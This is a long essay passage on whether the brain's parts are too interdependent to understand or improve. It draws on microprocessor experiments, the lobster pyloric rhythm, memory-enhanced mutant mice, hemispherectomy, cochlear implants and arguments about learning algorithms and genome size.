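Nobody has a complete explanation of the ganglion to check these methods against, but engineers have one for the 6502. The chip, which ran the Apple I and early Atari games, reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on other parts of the chip, such as a unit that adds two numbers. The chip stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. Its parts are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

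Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether standard neuroscience methods would recover this explanation. They used a simulation that other researchers had built from microscope photographs, covering the chip's 3,510 main transistors. The three "behaviours" they studied were starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

They began by disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 were each necessary for just one game. These perform basic operations, such as helping to add numbers, that the other games happened not to need during start-up, but the usual logic of such experiments might label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

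Jonas and Kording next measured tuning, which in neuroscience means how a cell's activity varies with some feature of the world. A few transistors switched on much more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness. None of the five example transistors they present had a direct role in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arose because the stages of a game differ in both brightness and computation.

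An analysis of the wiring did somewhat better. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one part of the chip into groups, some of which stored information while others mostly inverted signals. A neuroscientist might have called these groups cell types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected where each transistor sat in the circuit. The complete wiring diagram had made the simulation possible, but it didn't reveal what the circuits were computing.

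Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six combined signals. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These patterns were real, but they explained almost nothing about what the chip was computing. The method could detect only linear relationships, and the chip's only task was to start games. Sussillo and Barak had more success with artificial networks, partly because they searched the networks' equations for resting points instead of only summarising the networks' activity.

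Some of the other results would have badly misled a neuroscientist. The 6502 chip divides into components, yet average activity in small regions of it had roughly a power-law spectrum, much like the 1/f noise that Van Orden and his colleagues took as evidence that the mind doesn't divide into components.

The chip is a composed system in Levins's sense, with separate modules that engineers can test one by one, yet the methods still failed to explain it. Their failure to explain a brain is therefore only weak evidence that the brain is interdependent.

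### Is the comparison fair?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ greatly from processors. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, receive many more inputs and work far more in parallel. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, while brains evolved. Many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, so Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

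Neuroscientists may have an advantage, however, because a brain stores much of what an animal has learned in the same connections that do the processing. Brain regions can therefore be specialised in a way that the 6502's transistors are not. The silencing experiments in mice, for example, identified distinct contributions from visual and frontal cortex. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, and the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall lie in programs stored in memory, outside the processor, so searching the processor for them was likely to fail.

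Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that their experiments were badly suited to the chip. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating one arithmetic operation. Suppose a fault stops an adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. If an experimenter uses it to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 15, 136 of the 256 answers are correct and the other 120 are each too small by 16, so that 9 + 8 comes out as 1. The experimenter can work out what the broken part does from these errors alone, whereas loading Space Invaders would have shown only whether the game still starts.

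But only someone who already suspected that the chip adds numbers would run that experiment. Jonas and Kording agree that the most obvious help would have been a better theory, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

### One line of code

Byrnes's reply to the interdependence view starts with function for the same reason. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their environment, so he thinks that if a circuit does something useful, people should be able to say what it does and why that helps, and then write their own code to do the same thing. He therefore claims that only one line of code is needed to produce the ganglion's rhythm.

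We can check this with the lobster recordings. Let *T* be the length of a cycle, which averaged 1.509 seconds. Each group of neurons starts its burst a fraction *s* of the way through the cycle and keeps firing for a fraction *d* of the cycle.

| Neurons | Start, *s* | Duration, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0.385 |
| LP | 0.533 | 0.264 |
| PY | 0.758 | 0.348 |

A group is active at time *t* whenever the fractional part of *t*/*T* − *s* is less than *d*. That rule and six measured numbers reproduce the average rhythm, while the model Gonçalves and colleagues studied has 31 parameters. Anyone who needs a three-part rhythm for a machine can ignore the ion channels.

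Replacing the ganglion in a living crab would be harder. The real rhythm more than doubles in speed between 9°C and 30°C, and more than 30 substances modulate the ganglion. One of them makes a neuron that normally takes part only in the pyloric rhythm also join a second, slower rhythm (*Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, 2024). The crab's blood slows the isolated circuit, according to *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* (2025). A programmer could add a line of code for each effect, but would first have to decide which effects are useful to the crab and which are side effects of its chemistry. Byrnes's argument works because he chose a purpose that doesn't depend on these effects.

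Byrnes's argument is weaker when nobody knows a circuit's function. Someone who has only watched the 6502 start three games would probably describe its function as displaying pictures. The correct description, carrying out stored instructions, is short but hard to guess from the games. Even if Byrnes is right that every useful circuit has a clear description, researchers could take a very long time to find it.

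A function can also be complicated but still understandable. The 6502 has 56 kinds of instruction, and it takes a manual to describe fully what they do. Even so, programmers have written many emulators that run its software on modern computers without copying its transistors. If the brain's useful functions are like this, Byrnes's conclusion mostly holds, but reproducing them would take a large engineering project rather than one line of code.

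Human intelligence is an even harder case. Byrnes calls it a known target because people can list the abilities they want, such as holding a conversation or inventing new technology. Engineers can use this list to recognise success, but unlike the table of bursts, it doesn't tell them what to program. Byrnes expects the gap to close because he thinks every useful process in the neocortex must serve its main function of prediction and action. He also thinks researchers already vaguely understand how the neocortex does this, but admits that his confidence is a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

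### What would count as understanding?

Jonas and Kording consider several standards for understanding a system. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed that people understand a system when they can repair it. A stricter test is whether they can replace one part with an artificial substitute. A still stricter one would be whether they can explain the system at all three of Marr's levels.

The pyloric circuit passes some of these tests. Researchers can partly repair a circuit that has lost its natural supply of neuromodulators by adding some, which steadies the rhythm and restores its tolerance of heat. They can also describe the circuit's output and build models that reproduce it. They can't yet predict how a particular crab's circuit will fail in the heat without first measuring or disturbing it. The answer to Selverston's question depends on which of these abilities he was asking about.

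Yarkoni thinks that scientists often want an explanation simple enough to hold in one person's head, and he sees no good reason to expect one. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* he discusses the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people can think about whatever they like. Researchers have linked it to memories of one's own life, thoughts about other people and mind-wandering, yet many still ask what its core function is. Yarkoni replies that they either already know the answer or never will, because the network may have no single function beyond supporting what people tend to think about at rest.

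He illustrates the problem with an imaginary conversation in which a superintelligent machine explains its mind to a neuroscientist. The machine describes how its network grows, what limits its energy use and how its parts shape one another. The neuroscientist keeps asking for the core principle. The machine answers that there are plenty of important engineering principles, but that understanding how they fit together would require keeping several thousand pieces of information in mind at once.

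Yarkoni's warning is fair, but the conversation assumes that the machine's mind has no useful intermediate levels. Engineers don't keep all 3,510 of the 6502's transistors in mind either. They understand the chip because they can think about gates without thinking about transistors, and about adders without thinking about gates. The pyloric circuit may have similar levels. In the model that Gonçalves and colleagues analysed, conductances within the same neuron had to be closely matched to one another, while those in different neurons mostly did not. If real ganglia are like this, a researcher can treat each neuron as a unit for many purposes, even though its conductances are interdependent.

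## What happens when one part of a brain is changed?

Supporters of the interdependence view expect a change to one part of a working brain to do harm or have no effect. Biologists have made many such changes, mostly in mice. Most impair learning, but dozens improve it, and many children who lose a cerebral hemisphere still learn to speak and read.

### Algernon's law

Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect improvements to be rare. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, argued that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The law is named after a mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon* that becomes brilliant after an operation and later declines and dies. Mutation produces simple changes all the time. If one had made people much more intelligent without any drawback, its carriers would have left more descendants and everybody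 would have it by now. Any simple enhancement still available presumably has a hidden drawback.

Yudkowsky's reasoning here was almost the reverse of the interdependence view, though the two sound alike. He thought much of human cognition was too recent to contain many heavily interdependent mechanisms, so evolution should have been able to keep improving it. He therefore blamed hidden drawbacks for the lack of easy gains. In a 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: improvement via evolution*, he wrote that complex systems are not necessarily harder to improve, because a single gene can control a lot of coordinated machinery.

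He also allowed three exceptions. People might accept a trade-off, such as becoming brilliant at one thing and worse at others. What benefits our genes may not benefit us. And engineers could combine changes that are harmful separately but compensate for one another, which evolution would need eons to put together. Only this last exception depends on interactions between parts, as in the earlier example of the design that scores 100, where changes X and Y help only as a pair.

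The essayist Gwern Branwen finds further exceptions in the law's wording, which doesn't rule out complicated or minor enhancements. In an online exchange with a commenter called api, he readily accepted that a gain of ten IQ points was possible. Yudkowsky later dismissed his original formulation of the law as a product of his youth.

A different objection is that evolution has not had enough time. Finney (2002) pointed out that our ancestors have had perhaps 50,000 generations since intelligence began to set them apart from other apes. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many in about six years, so some straightforward improvements may not have evolved yet.

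### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, apply the same idea to any proposed enhancement by asking, "Why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge and advise great caution if nobody can answer it.

A change to the brain that evolution did not produce may still benefit us because circumstances have changed. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. A mutation that increased the brain's energy use could have been disastrous when food was scarce, but a person with plenty of food can meet the extra demand. We may also want something that natural selection does not favour, such as contraception. In that case, Bostrom and Sandberg compare us to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into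 a crude device for collecting rain.

The remaining answers concern the limits of evolution. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) discusses the human appendix, which easily becomes infected. Removing it might have improved our ancestors' chances of survival. A surgeon can remove it in one step, but selection could not shrink it away gradually because a smaller appendix is *more* prone to infection.

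Selection is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to rise in frequency from 0.01% to 50%. They describe this mutation as recessive, but the figure fits one that helps even in a single copy. A recessive mutation with the same advantage would need about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody inherits two copies. The slowness of selection supports Finney's objection, at least for modest improvements.

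Only some of these answers involve interdependence. If interdependence is the main obstacle, a single change should rarely improve anything, but if the main obstacle is trade-offs, a single change should often improve one ability while using more energy, reducing safety or weakening another ability.

### Mice that learn faster

In 1999 the Princeton neurobiologist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of one gene, *NR2B*. It codes for part of the NMDA receptor, which lets calcium into a neuron only if a signal arrives from another neuron while the receiving neuron is already active. The calcium starts a process that can strengthen the synapse between the two neurons. Receptors that contain NR2B can let in more calcium because their currents last longer, but animals make less NR2B as they mature. The extra copies kept NR2B levels high in the forebrain.

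Scientific American's *Making Smart Mice* reports that in tests, the altered mice recognised an object they had seen several days earlier, while ordinary mice treated it as new. The altered mice also showed more fear than ordinary mice when they returned to a chamber where they had received shocks, whether tested after an hour, a day or ten days. Once the shocks stopped, they calmed down sooner. They learned the position of a hidden ramp in a pool in three sessions, compared with six for ordinary mice.

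Wang, Cui and colleagues later found the same improvement in rats (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009). Cui, Jin and colleagues found that the mice also had better working memory (*Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation*, 2011).

But Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) reported in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* that the mice reacted more strongly than other mice to inflammation, though they reacted normally to brief pain. The extra NR2B was also present in two forebrain areas involved in pain.

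The NR2B mice are one case among many. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) lists 47 genetic alterations that improved performance on at least one memory test. Lee remarks that such improvements are not rare, although it might seem naive to expect them from changing a single molecule in something as complex as the brain. Several of the alterations also made something else worse.

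| Genetic change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Extra NR2B | Memory for objects, places and fear; unlearning of fear | Response to inflammatory pain |
| Extra AC1, an enzyme | Memory for objects | Unlearning of fear |
| Calcineurin, an enzyme, inhibited | Memory for fear and unpleasant tastes | Unlearning of both |
| FKBP12, a protein, removed | Memory for fear | Relearning after a change; more repetitive behaviour |
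| GCN2, an enzyme, removed | Memory for places after light training | Memory for fear |

The list counts heavily against the strongest claim about local change. But its 47 successes can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many alterations researchers have tried, and Lee says that most alterations impair memory. The tests also measured memory, not intelligence in general.

Of the 47 alterations on the list, 26 delete a gene or switch it off. Mutations that disable a gene are among the easiest for evolution to produce, so if disabling one of these genes made a wild mouse better off, wild mice should mostly have lost it already. That suggests the alterations have drawbacks of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, which may never affect a mouse in a warm cage with regular meals. Alexander McGirr of the University of British Columbia reported that mice with a mutation in the gene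 for the enzyme PDE4B were better at finding a hidden platform, remembering where they had been in a maze, and remembering other mice. His team also found that these mice were less afraid of the smell of cat urine.

Lee's review also contains evidence for entanglement. Researchers had measured long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of synapses, in 38 of the enhanced types, and 36 had more of it than normal. But Lee lists 13 other genetic changes that increased potentiation without improving memory, and most of them made memory worse, so a researcher could not tell from increased potentiation alone that a mouse's memory had improved.

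*Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* offers an explanation for some of these failures. Synapses also need to weaken when their activity is unrelated to what the animal is learning, or the memory gets lost in background noise. Mice with altered NMDA receptors learned better when the alteration increased strengthening and left weakening intact, but their memory suffered when it also reduced weakening. So the effect of one change depends on another process, but researchers can measure and account for that process once they identify it.

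### Human DNA in mouse brains

Debra Silver's group at Duke University reported in 2025 that mice given the human version of HARE5 grew brains about 6.5% larger. HARE5 is an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that affects how active a gene is, and the human version increases the production of the cells that generate neurons. The same year, Robert Darnell's group at Rockefeller University gave mice the human version of the protein NOVA1, which differs from the mouse version by a single amino acid, and the mice's calls changed.

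Neither result shows that the mice became more intelligent, but an older experiment comes closer. *Serpina3n*, the mouse counterpart of the human gene *SERPINA3*, is not active while the mouse brain is developing. The review *Unraveling Neurodevelopment* reports that when researchers put the human gene into mice, the animals grew more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex. Their normally smooth cortex developed folds, and as adults they learned and remembered better.

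In *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, Tan, Higgins and colleagues (2025) removed HAR123 from mice. This sequence of only 442 DNA letters is found in all mammals but has changed unusually fast in humans. Mice without it were less flexible in their thinking and had a different ratio of neurons to supporting cells in parts of the hippocampus. This shows that the sequence matters for flexibility, but not that the human version would make a mouse more flexible.

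These single changes to the genome affect more than one part of the brain, as Jacob's account of regulatory mutations would suggest. An extra supply of neurons arrives early, and the rest of the brain develops around it.

### Thousands of small differences

People differ at millions of places in their DNA, so researchers can look for genetic links to intelligence without altering anyone's genes. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) compared the DNA of about three million people with how long they had spent in education, and found 3,952 separate variants associated with time in education. Each copy of a typical variant is associated with one or two extra weeks of schooling. A score that adds up the effects of variants across the genome accounts for 12% to 16% of the differences in schooling between people.

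Schooling is a rough measure of intelligence, and part of its association with genetic scores comes from families. The association fell by about half when the researchers took account of the parents' scores. Studies of intelligence tests have smaller samples. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence in a study of 269,867 people, and their genetic score accounted for at most 5.2% of the differences in intelligence.

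Damaging mutations in any of more than a thousand genes can cause intellectual disability, but no known variant raises intelligence by nearly as much as these mutations lower it. Yudkowsky's law predicts this imbalance. But the same is true of a knife blade already close to its best angle, where a change can make the blade much worse but only slightly better. The imbalance therefore doesn't show that the genes' effects depend on one another.

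The effects of the common variants do seem to add together. Okbay and colleagues looked for variants where two copies did not have twice the effect of one, and found none that passed their statistical threshold. William Hill, Michael Goddard and Peter Visscher had already argued, in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (2008), that adding up separate effects usually accounts for most of the genetic differences in a population. This seems odd if the parts of the brain all depend on one another.

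It is much less odd once we separate how people differ from how one person works. Suppose ability is the product of ten components, each with an average value of 1. If any component is zero, ability is zero, and the effect of changing one component always depends on the other nine. Suppose also that each person's components are each slightly above or below average, at random. The table shows how much of the variation in ability can be explained by a model that only adds up ten separate effects.

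| Each component differs from average by | Variation explained by adding separate effects |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 30% |

With differences of 5%, raising one component from 0.95 to 1.05 adds between 0.085 and 0.115 to the ability of about 82% of people. Since the effect is similar for most people, addition works well. The interactions only become obvious when the changes are large, such as when a surgeon removes a component.

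So additive statistics are compatible with both a thoroughly interdependent brain and one made of independent parts, and we can't use them to distinguish the two. But they are encouraging for small improvements, because a change that helps one person will probably help most others. In this example the interactions even make improvement easier. A person with all ten components 5% above average has an ability of 1.63, whereas adding the separate effects predicts only 1.5. Real components may not combine so well, since many probably have a best level above which increases do harm.

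### Sudden silence and permanent loss

Removing a part is a much larger change, and the result depends on when the experimenter measures it. Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. When they temporarily silenced the motor cortex of rats that had learned a precisely timed sequence of movements, the rats performed the sequence badly. But rats that had permanently lost the same area recovered the skill without retraining.

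The researchers found the same contrast in zebra finches, small songbirds that learn a courtship song. Temporarily silencing a region called Nif badly disrupted the song, but after permanent damage to Nif, the song recovered within days. Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls singing, and the sudden loss of those signals disturbed HVC's activity. The song recovered as HVC's activity returned to normal.

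This could happen if, for example, a neuron in HVC fires only when its total input exceeds 80 units, and it normally receives 100, including 30 from Nif. Silencing Nif leaves 70, so the neuron stops firing, even if all the signals that specify the song come from elsewhere. If the neuron then becomes 15% more sensitive, the 70 units have the effect of about 80.5, and it fires again. An experiment that ended before this recovery would make it look as if Nif held part of the song, when it was only supplying background drive.

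In the silencing experiments in mice, then, a region may seem unnecessary because another can substitute for it, as Druckmann and his collaborators found in the frontal cortex, or seem necessary only because it keeps another region in its normal working range. Recovery does not prove that a region does nothing, either. Ölveczky's group had also found that rats without a motor cortex could still perform a timed sequence they already knew but could not learn it from scratch.

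### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one entire hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. These patients usually lose half of their field of vision and much of the fine control of one hand, but many of them walk, talk and go to school. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested 40 people who had the operation in childhood. They were more than 80% accurate on average at recognising words and faces, whichever hemisphere remained, though people with two hemispheres did better. Recognising words normally depends mainly on the left hemisphere and recognising faces more on the right, so the remaining hemisphere had taken on work that the two usually divide.

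Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere as children. The usual networks were recognisable in the remaining half. Regions within each network were about as strongly connected as in other people, but connections between networks were stronger. These brains may manage with less tissue by depending more on interaction between networks.

The surgery shows how far a developing brain can reorganise, but an adult brain may be much less flexible. An adult whose left hemisphere is badly damaged by a stroke often has lasting trouble with language. The children's healthy hemispheres may also have begun to take over before the operation because the diseased ones were working so poorly.

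### Parts from outside

A cochlear implant is a much cruder replacement for the ear's inner hair cells, which turn sound into nerve signals. A healthy inner ear has about 3,500 of these cells, while the implant has at most 22 or so electrodes. A processor splits sound into frequency bands and sends the strength of each band to a different electrode. More than a million people have received an implant, and many of those who lost their hearing as adults can follow a conversation in a quiet room, although music usually sounds poor through the implant.

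A cochlear implant works partly because the ear has a simple connection to the brain. The inner ear arranges frequencies in order along its length, so engineers know where each electrode should go. If the auditory nerve is missing or damaged, surgeons can place electrodes on the brainstem instead, but patients usually understand much less speech, partly because the frequencies there are harder to reach in order.

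The brain has to do the rest. Speech often sounds mechanical or unintelligible when doctors first switch the cochlear implant on, then becomes clearer over months of use. But people born deaf who first receive one as adults seldom learn to understand speech by sound alone. The engineers could therefore design the implant without knowing how the brain understands language, but they depended on the brain's ability to learn from the implant's signals.

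A much more drastic replacement came in September 2026. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford engineered mice to lack almost all of their cerebral cortex and transplanted human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) describes how the tissue filled the space, developed many types of cell and formed working connections with the mouse's brain and spinal cord. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) reports that human cells made up nearly half of the brain's volume, and that these mice did better in mazes than engineered mice without the transplant. The comparison mice had almost no cortex, so this is a low standard, but it is remarkable that tissue from another species helped at all when nobody had specified how to wire it in.

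### Is robustness evidence for interdependence?

If a brain were like a Rube Goldberg machine, losing one part should stop everything after it. By that standard, the recovery of the songbirds and the children counts strongly against the view. A defender can reply that brains survive damage *because* their parts depend on one another, which lets the remaining parts adjust to a disturbance. The crab's stomach circuit partly recovers in this way, and its degeneracy means it can recover to many different working settings.

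If every impairment and every recovery showed that the parts are interdependent, no experiment could count against the view. The timing of a recovery helps to distinguish a system that adjusts from one with an independent spare part, which should take over at once. In the finches, the song collapsed and came back over several days, which suggests that HVC depended on Nif and then adjusted to its absence. This is equally good evidence that the parts depend on one another and that such a system can tolerate a large local change.

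Adjustment could still make a brain hard to improve. If neurons compensate for lost input by becoming more sensitive, they may compensate for extra input by becoming less sensitive, which would cancel the benefit. This is a more plausible reason for brains to resist improvement than fragility. But the benefit isn't always cancelled. Lee reports that the NR2B mice still learned and remembered better than ordinary mice when they were old.

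## Is there a simple learning algorithm beneath the complexity?

One extra gene made the NR2B mice better at several kinds of learning, because it changed how easily their synapses strengthen. This result fits the main alternative to the interdependence view. According to this alternative, an adult brain is complex because it has learned so much, but the rule it learns by is simple. If so, people who want to build intelligence could ignore most of the brain's complexity, because similar complexity would develop in any system that had the rule and enough experience.

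### From columns to a universal learner

In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells stacked vertically tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, while cells a little to one side might respond to another kind. Mountcastle named these stacks columns. According to *The life of the cortical column*, he later called the column an "elementary unit of organization" of the entire cortex. If every column does the same job, the visual cortex handles vision only because its signals come from the eyes.

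This proposal grew into the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, which holds that all regions of the cerebral cortex run roughly the same learning algorithm. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, extended it in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He contrasts this hypothesis with the evolved modules that psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby favour. In Cannell's view, the genome supplies a learning rule, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else.

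As evidence, Cannell points to skills that evolution cannot have prepared the cortex for. Some blind people click their tongues and use the echoes to find their way. When Lore Thaler and colleagues (2011) scanned two of them, the echoes activated the cortex that normally handles vision. But Cannell admits that anatomists find the same areas in the same places across brains, which seems to favour evolved modules.

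### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The best-known experiment on cortical uniformity used newborn ferrets, whose brain connections are still growing. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues damaged one of the areas that nerve fibres from the eyes normally reach. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how they also cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which began sending visual signals to the auditory cortex.

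In 2000 the team reported that the auditory cortex of these ferrets had developed an orientation map, in which patches of cells responded best to edges at particular angles. The map was similar to the one in the visual cortex but less orderly. The team also trained ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to respond differently to sounds and lights. The ferrets still recognised lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on the rewired side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could hardly detect the lights, though they still responded to sounds.

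Cannell concludes that auditory cortex can become visual cortex. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) deny that any area of cortex takes on a new kind of computation, even early in life. They think areas that seem to do so are using abilities they already had. They argue that noticing a light doesn't require an orientation map, so the ferret results may show only that auditory cortex can detect a signal, which it already does with sound.

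This objection weakens Cannell's conclusion more than it weakens the case for cortical uniformity. If auditory cortex can process visual input because it treats all its inputs in much the same way as visual cortex does, Mountcastle was at least partly right. Sur's team had likewise suggested that the primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations" whatever the input. But both areas in the experiment process signals that come almost directly from the senses, so the result is much weaker evidence about the areas that handle language or planning.

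### Regions that start out useless

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum must learn before they are useful. At first, their outputs help the animal no more often than chance, like those of an artificial network with random weights. These regions make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain specific circuits that work from birth.

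Learning from scratch does not mean starting as a blank slate, because the genome still provides the rules by which synapses change, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. Byrnes adds that the cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch. So although Byrnes also accepts cortical uniformity and a simple learning rule, someone could reject both and still agree that the cortex learns from scratch.

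In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the innate circuits to what programmers call business logic, code that spells out particular requirements, such as which form a company must attach to a tax return in Texas. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. The visual cortex couldn't do this job, because learning determines which of its neurons respond to birds, so genes can't connect those neurons to anything in advance. The innate circuits also send rewards and other training signals to the learning regions. On his account, these signals are why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, although their cortices learn in similar ways.

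Recent maps of the cell types in the mouse brain fit this division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) reports that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types of neuron, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many more specialised types. The review gives swallowing as an example of why these regions need them. A brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in order while adjusting for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach.

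If Byrnes is right, the most diverse parts of the brain may not be the most interdependent. A mouse that lost its bird detector, for example, could presumably still swallow. These parts aren't fully independent, though, since the circuits that respond to undernourishment affect hunger, fertility and sensitivity to pain. The cortex has more repetitive components, but years of learning may have made their connections depend heavily on one another.

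Newborn animals should provide a test, because any useful behaviour they have not learned must come from the innate circuits. Rat pups without a cortex appear to suckle normally. But a three-month-old baby has been awake for about four million seconds, and learning may begin in the womb. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that in animals that have never seen anything, neurons in the visual cortex already respond most strongly to edges at particular angles. Byrnes suggests that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina could serve as training data before the eyes open. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If evolved activity patterns reliably train the same map into every animal, the map is nearly as innate as one that genes wire directly.

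Byrnes also replies directly to the Rube Goldberg image. He points out that people invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in the environment where humans evolved. He can see how a learner might get there from very general regularities, such as the fact that things are often composed of other things. He can't see how a "horrifically-complicated-Rube-Goldberg-machine of an algorithm" would. This is a good argument against a mind that consists only of tools for ancestral problems, but it is weaker against a general learner with many interacting parts. An operating system, for example, has millions of lines of code and can run programs that its designers never imagined.

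### What fits in a genome?

Supporters of a compact learning rule often appeal to the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has some hundred trillion synapses. Recording one bit for each, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 12.5 terabytes, the capacity of about 16,000 genomes. Recording which of 100 billion neurons each synapse connects to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or about 600,000 genomes in total.

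The genome therefore can't specify each synapse separately. Innate design can contain at most 775 megabytes of independent information, and the real amount must be much lower, because the same genome builds the rest of the body and much of it has no known function. The remaining detail in an adult brain has to come from repetition, chance or experience.

All three probably contribute. One genetic instruction can apply to every cell of a given type. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and Byrnes thinks chance determines which nearby fibres each one connects to. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells. Random connections are useless until later cells learn which ones carry anything helpful, so Byrnes counts the randomness as further evidence for learning from scratch. Experience also provides plenty of information. Kristin Koch and colleagues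 (2006) estimated that a human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second. At that rate, a hundred trillion bits would arrive in about four months, although many would be redundant.

However, the size of the genome doesn't show that the innate part is simple. At 40 characters a line, 775 megabytes is about 19 million lines of text. Even if only a tenth of it concerned the brain, that would leave room for a program of nearly two million lines, all of which could depend on one another. A small program can also be hard to find. A string of 1,000 bits is only as long as 125 characters of ordinary text, but there are about 10³⁰¹ possible strings of that length. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, fits on a page, but researchers took decades to discover it and learn what it could do.

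Critics of the argument reply that a genome guides development and contains no map of the brain. Genes make proteins, and cells then respond to their neighbours, to chemical signals and to electrical activity. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Family Tree* reports a theory that brain cells inherit their position and identity from their parent cells and stay near their relatives, without central direction. A short genome could therefore produce a structure that nobody can describe briefly without rerunning its development. Researchers can't identify the learning rule from the genome sequence alone.

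The reply is correct, but innate design is still limited. Development can turn a few instructions into a very complicated structure, but natural selection can shape that structure only through what parents pass on, which is mostly DNA. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, stresses how much animals can do because of structures they are born with. He says human brains have circuits "primed and ready to learn language". A small genome can prepare such circuits as long as it doesn't have to specify each connection.

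### Nielsen's thousand lines

The physicist Michael Nielsen considers the question in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to his online textbook on neural networks. He starts with the roughly 125 million DNA base pairs at which humans and chimpanzees differ, which hold 250 million bits, and assumes that half of those bits concern the brain. That is about as much information as 25 million English words. Nobody could master it alone, but a group of specialists might.

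Nielsen compares this with the 70 quadrillion bits needed to describe every connection in a human brain using ten numbers for each, which is about half a billion times as many. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because building a human brain also requires the instructions that humans share with chimpanzees. Using the whole genome reduces the ratio to about 11 million, but his point still holds.

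Nielsen finds the other evidence inconclusive. The rewired ferrets suggest common principles, although the tests of their vision were crude. Behaviours found in all human cultures, such as music and the use of pronouns, point the other way, as do the hundreds of distinct brain regions that persuaded Minsky there was no single principle. Nielsen replies that those regions might still follow common principles, just as comets and planets follow the same law of gravity.

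Nielsen admits to a prejudice in favour of a simple algorithm, but he expects intelligence to require many powerful ideas and doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines. He still advises researchers to act as if a very simple algorithm exists, because optimists try more things. This is sensible research advice, but it isn't evidence about brains. Programmers can now write the core code for training a small language model in a few hundred lines, though the model also needs a lot of text to learn from.

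### Twenty or thirty processes

The brain might use a small number of basic processes, which would fall between a single algorithm and a system too complex to understand. Marblestone and Karnofsky (2016) discussed this possibility in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*. Marblestone, then a neuroscientist at MIT, thought the question was open. He said that even 20 or 30 processes would count as few, because researchers could try to understand all of them and how they interact.

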